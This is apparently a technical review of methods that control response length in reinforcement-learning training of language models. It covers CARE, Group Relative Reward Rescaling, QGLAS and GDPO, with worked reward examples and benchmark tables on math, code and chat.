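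Unlike a thinking budget, Bolt's optional conversational mode also controls the final answer, by adding an instruction to keep replies concise and lightly formatted. The developers chose the instruction's wording with an internal test that compares answers, without their traces, to human-written references. The test averages a brevity score and a quality score. Bolt scored 82.5 with thinking and 78.7 without, and the Google model scored 80.0 and 75.4. These averages don't show how much shorter Bolt's answers were.

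### Letting the model choose how long to think

A switch or budget requires someone to decide how much the model should think about each prompt. Another approach is to train the model to adjust the length of its own reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's sampled answers to determine, for each question, whether training should favor longer or shorter reasoning.

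The first experiments used simpler rewards on Qwen3 models. One subtracted a length penalty from the score for a correct answer. With Qwen3-4B, responses got shorter at first but later grew again, mainly because wrong responses became longer. The opposite reward, which gave a bonus for length, produced longer responses with more repetition. Length mattered most on questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct response. Extra thinking made little difference on questions the model almost always or almost never solved.

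Their method, CARE, sorts the responses to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward for response *i* is

rᵢ = yᵢ + d · Lᵢ / L_max

where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Lᵢ is the response's length and L_max is the maximum length. The direction *d* is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, 1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they are equal.

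Suppose the maximum is 10,000 tokens and the model writes four responses to a math problem.

| Tokens | Correct | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 6,000 | No | −0.6 | −1.55 | −1.73 |
| 8,000 | Yes | 0.2 | −0.21 | 0.58 |

The shorter half is more accurate, so *d* is −1. The update favors the two short correct responses and slightly discourages the long one, although it is also correct. Weng and colleagues blamed this kind of reversal for some of the harm from NVIDIA's length terms.

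A small group of responses can also give the wrong direction. If four of eight responses are correct and length has no effect on accuracy, the shorter and longer halves still differ in accuracy about 49% of the time. These errors go both ways, so some should cancel over many questions.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On HMMT 2026, a math competition, accuracy was up to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens on average than before training. The resulting model adjusts the length of its responses without a flag or budget.

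CARE has no direct effect on questions that the model always answers correctly, such as 2 + 3, because both halves are equally accurate. The model can learn to reason more briefly on such questions only by generalizing from harder ones. CARE also depends on knowing which responses are correct. On an open-ended chat prompt, a developer would have to compare the halves by a reward model's scores, and a length bias in the reward model would inflate the longer half's scores.

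## Group Relative Reward Rescaling: one length rule for both kinds of reward

Tencent's fixed length thresholds apply only to chat prompts, and CARE works only when answers can be marked correct or incorrect. Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³) uses one formula for both rule-based and learned rewards. It multiplies each response's reward by a number that shrinks as the response gets longer relative to the others in its group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (ICML 2026) reports that, in separate experiments on math, code and chat, GR³ produced much shorter responses than ordinary GRPO, with similar or higher scores.

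The researchers made the penalty about 250 times weaker for chat than for math and code. Their results show that the same formula can work with either reward, but they report no run that trained one model with both, so it's unclear whether the formula limits carry-over.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

If Rᵢ is a response's original reward, ℓᵢ its length and ℓ̄ the average length in its group, the new reward is

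R̂ᵢ = Rᵢ · 1 / (1 + α · ℓᵢ / ℓ̄)

The constant α sets how strongly length reduces the reward. With α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%.

The table applies this formula to three hypothetical responses to a math problem. For comparison, it shows a penalty that subtracts the strength times ℓᵢ / ℓ̄.

| Response | Original reward | Subtracted, strength 0.33 | Multiplied, α = 0.33 | Subtracted, strength 0.6 | Multiplied, α = 0.6 |
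|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

At a strength of 0.6, subtraction gives the short wrong answer and the long correct one the same reward, so GRPO discourages both equally. A stronger penalty would give the wrong answer the higher reward. Multiplication gives the correct answer the higher reward at any strength, because its reward is a positive fraction of 1 while the wrong answer's stays at 0.

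The difference is larger when all three answers are wrong. With subtraction, the rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's normalization turns that difference into full-sized advantages of 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39. These advantages are the same however weak the penalty is, so the model can learn to stop early on problems it cannot solve. With multiplication, all three rewards are zero and the group has no effect.

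Other methods avoid this problem by subtracting the penalty only from correct answers. For rewards of 0 and 1, that is equivalent to multiplying. But a reward model's scores have no natural cutoff between correct and wrong. When the GR³ researchers tried various cutoffs in chat training, every version earned a lower reward than ordinary GRPO and made responses shorter than the starting model's.

Multiplicative rescaling does not penalize wrong answers for length, since they earn zero at any length. This could be a weakness, because He and colleagues found that wrong responses got longer when only correct ones were penalized for length. Similarly, when Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses and trained on only the eight shortest, responses still got longer, perhaps because the model no longer learned from its long mistakes. GR³ may partly avoid this problem because its token-level loss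 penalizes long wrong answers more in total.

### Which scores can be multiplied

The formula assumes that rewards are never negative. Suppose two poor replies to the landlord prompt each score −2, and the multiplier is 0.82 for the short one and 0.60 for the long one. Their new rewards are −1.64 and −1.20, so the longer reply gets the higher reward. With a verifier that gives −1 for a wrong answer, as in *DAPO* and Tencent's recipe, the formula would likewise penalize long wrong answers less than short ones.

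The position of zero also matters when all scores are positive. Adding 10 to every score leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged but changes GR³'s. If a short reply scores 1 and a better, longer one scores 2, the same multipliers give rewards of 0.82 and 1.20, so the better reply gets the higher reward. With 10 added to both scores, the rewards become 9.02 and 7.20, and the shorter reply gets the higher reward. Reward models are trained to rank answers, so their zero point is usually arbitrary.

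To fix the scale for chat, the researchers compare each reply with a reference reply to the same prompt and apply the sigmoid function σ:

R = σ(reply's score − reference reply's score)

A reply that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores two points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores two points lower gets 0.12. All rewards now lie between 0 and 1, and the worst replies have rewards near zero, so they gain almost nothing from being short.

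The researchers express this property by separating a reward's distance from the group average into parts. If S is the length multiplier, then

RS − mean(RS) = mean(S) · (R − mean(R)) + R · (S − mean(S)) − cov(R, S)

The second term, the effect of length, is proportional to R, so length matters most among good responses. A subtracted penalty gives length a fixed weight, so length affects good and bad responses equally.

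### Math, code and chat results

For math and code, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are small models already trained on R1's responses. For chat, they trained Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode with a Skywork reward model. The table shows the 7B reasoning model and the 8B chat model.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Tokens | GRPO | Tokens | GR³ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
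| AIME 2024 | 52.4 | 13,213 | 57.1 | 11,079 | 60.1 | 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 | 14,032 | 44.7 | 12,540 | 46.9 | 8,582 |
| MATH500 | 92.1 | 3,994 | 92.1 | 5,006 | 94.0 | 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 37.7 | 11,496 | 42.4 | 10,956 | 41.6 | 7,504 |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 69.7 | 4,121 | 71.1 | 4,794 | 70.9 | 2,127 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.2 | 1,171 | 90.6 | 2,343 | 92.8 | 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 50.2 | 778 | 53.5 | 1,670 | 55.8 | 765 |

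Compared with GRPO, GR³ shortened math responses by 28% (AIME 2024) to 65% (MATH500), and its accuracy was higher. On code, it shortened responses by 32% and 56%, and its accuracy fell by less than one point.

In chat, GRPO doubled response length, while GR³ kept it almost unchanged. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO increased the average AlpacaEval answer from 737 tokens to 1,993, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. With GR³, answers averaged 859 tokens and the win rate rose to 44.1%. Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length, so longer answers may have helped GRPO, but GR³ still matched or beat it.

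The researchers suggest that GR³ outperforms GRPO because shorter responses concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter, but they don't test this explanation. The improvement could also come from more responses finishing within the training limit of 16,384 tokens.

### How far to cut

The researchers also varied α in math training on the 1.5B model.

| α | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
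|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 16,531 | 83.9% | 5,399 |
| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |

Increasing α from 0.33 to 1 shortened AIME responses by only another 25% but removed two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy. On MATH500, accuracy fell below the starting model's.

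A length penalty that suits one benchmark can be too strong for another. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, the run that scored best on AIME 2024 produced responses about half as long as those from the run without a length penalty. But on the harder AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with response length. Between the runs with the shortest and longest responses, it rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, they found that strong length penalties still lowered accuracy when every run had the same computing time, even though this gave the runs with shorter responses more training steps.

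A length penalty that is too strong can also lower accuracy on easy problems. Peng and colleagues applied a linear length penalty to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small math model. On GSM8K, responses fell from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. Their own method compares lengths only among correct answers and weakens the penalty on problems the model often gets wrong. It kept accuracy at 86.9% with responses of 672 tokens.

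The way a method scales differences in length can cause this kind of excessive shortening. An earlier method divides them by their standard deviation within the group, so when a model answers an easy problem in nearly the same number of tokens every time, a few extra tokens count as a large excess. In the GR³ researchers' test, this method's MATH500 accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for GRPO, while its AIME 2024 responses still averaged more than 10,000 tokens. NVIDIA's length term also magnifies small differences because it scales each group to its own range. GR³ divides by the average length instead. With α = 0.33, the multipliers for 1,000 and 1,040 tokens in a group of similar responses differ by less than 0.01.

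To choose α, the researchers imagine a response with the group's highest reward and average length, and require that its advantage not be negative:

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ mean(R̂)

The researchers pick the largest α that satisfies this condition in at least 99.9% of groups early in training. The condition fails whenever all answers are correct and their lengths differ. If all three responses in the first table were correct, their average reward at α = 0.33 would be 0.77, but a response of average length would earn 0.75. They therefore leave such groups out of training. GR³ has no direct effect on problems the model always solves, but the large reduction in length on MATH500 suggests that the brevity it learns on problems it sometimes gets wrong carries over to them.

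### A much weaker penalty for chat

The researchers used α = 0.33 for math and code but 0.00133 for chat. At the lower value, a reply of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. It is surprising that such a small difference could halve the length of replies compared with GRPO.

The sigmoid may explain this. Suppose a short reply has 75% of the average length and a better reply has 125%. Early in training, the short reply might score the same as the reference and the better one two points higher. The sigmoid turns these leads into about 0.50 and 0.88, so the better reply wins. Later, the two replies might beat the reference by 8 and 10 points. The sigmoid turns these leads into 0.9997 and 0.99995, which differ by less than the replies' length multipliers do. The shorter reply now wins, even though the reward model still scores it two points lower, and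 GRPO's normalization then magnifies its tiny lead.

This would fit the observed training pattern, in which chat replies first grew and then shrank. The researchers interpret this as the model first improving its replies and then removing surplus text. But if the sigmoid is the cause, the length penalty becomes stronger because the reward no longer rises when quality improves.

In a mixed run, a developer could set α separately for each reward source, so that math and chat use the same formula at different strengths. To find out whether shortening chat replies also shortens math reasoning, the developer would still need a comparison run with the length rule turned off for one source. The published chat runs used non-thinking models, so they don't cover thinking traces before chat replies.

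### Keeping length out of the quality comparison

Weng and colleagues argue that GR³ is less suitable for open-ended tasks because a response's length can reverse whether training favors it, as it can with NVIDIA's length terms. They applied GR³ with α = 0.3 to stored groups of responses and counted how often an advantage changed sign. The rate was 5.1% with a learned reward model, 18.6% with a rubric-based judge and 11.5% with a judge that gave an overall score. When they converted the same graded scores to pass or fail, the kind of reward verifiers typically give, the average rate fell from 11.7% to 0.3%.

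Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), is the method they also tested against NVIDIA's length terms:

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ + λ · hᵢ

Here Aᵢ depends only on quality. The factor hᵢ is positive only for favored responses shorter than the average favored response, and it reaches 1 at half that average length. The strength λ generally grows with the spread of scores in the group.

Suppose four landlord replies score 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72, and the last two are 400 and 600 tokens long. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments, those two replies have advantages of 0.145 and 0.165. The 400-token reply gets a bonus of 0.062, which moves it ahead of the 600-token reply. If the 600-token reply had scored 0.95, the advantages would be 0.09 and 0.34, and a bonus of 0.09 for the shorter reply would still leave it well behind.

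When responses were about a third shorter, QGLAS kept all of Qwen3-4B's improvement in quality, while GR³ kept only 75.5%. QGLAS scored 2.0 to 4.1 points higher in all three repeated runs. It also kept 99.4% of the improvement under each of the two judges, with responses 28% to 29% shorter.

Sign reversals explain only part of the difference between GR³ and QGLAS. When the researchers set every reversed GR³ advantage to zero, the share of the improvement that remained rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, which closed less than half of the gap to QGLAS.

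The comparison tests GR³'s formula under different conditions from its published chat experiment. Weng and colleagues compared each reply with the group's median score, softened the sigmoid and omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation. These choices keep rewards away from the flat end of the sigmoid, which may be why they needed a much larger α. Their results still raise doubts about GR³'s method of choosing α. Every value they tried passed the 99.9% test, including 0.6, which kept only 45.4% of the improvement. Picking the largest passing value would therefore have meant using an α of at least 0.6.

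QGLAS could also work with a verifier. All correct answers would have the same quality, so shorter ones would get the bonus at full strength, and longer correct answers would keep their original advantages. Weng and colleagues trained only on open-ended prompts, so this remains untested.

### Normalizing the length term separately

A developer who prefers to add a length term can change how the algorithm combines it with the main reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a method from NVIDIA that normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

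Aᵢ = w₁ · (R₁ᵢ − mean(R₁)) / std(R₁) + w₂ · (R₂ᵢ − mean(R₂)) / std(R₂)

A second normalization across the whole batch keeps the overall size of the advantages stable.

This changes the effect of a reward's weight. GRPO adds the rewards first, so the influence of length depends on how much the main reward varies in each group. Suppose a length reward with a weight of 0.1 is 1 for responses within a limit and 0 for longer ones. Two of the four responses in a group are within the limit. The table shows the influence of length relative to the main reward, using the chat scores from the earlier GRPO example.

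| Main rewards in the group | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Math: two correct, two wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chat: 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Math: all correct | Only length counts, at full strength | Only length counts, at a tenth of full strength |

Under GRPO, a length reward weight that has a mild effect on math can dominate on chat, where scores are close together. Under GDPO, the same weight has the same relative influence on both. However, GDPO also scales up small differences in length, so with a continuous length reward, a gap of 40 tokens would count as much as one of 4,000.

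Separate normalization doesn't ensure that correctness takes priority over length. Suppose two correct answers exceed the length limit and one wrong answer stays within it. With equal weights, the two normalized rewards cancel, so all three advantages are zero. The paper presents this combination as one where GDPO gives nonzero advantages, but that requires unequal weights.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model may optimize an easy reward, such as one for brevity, even when a harder reward has a larger weight. They therefore grant the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In math, this means that only correct answers are rewarded for brevity. The multiplication in GR³ has a similar effect.

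In the GDPO math experiments, GDPO's accuracy on AIME was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and up to 2.3% higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and more of its responses stayed short. The correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. The GDPO experiments cover math, code and tool calls, all with checkable rewards. The advantage for chat in the table follows from the formula, and confirming it would require a run that mixes verifier and reward-model scores.
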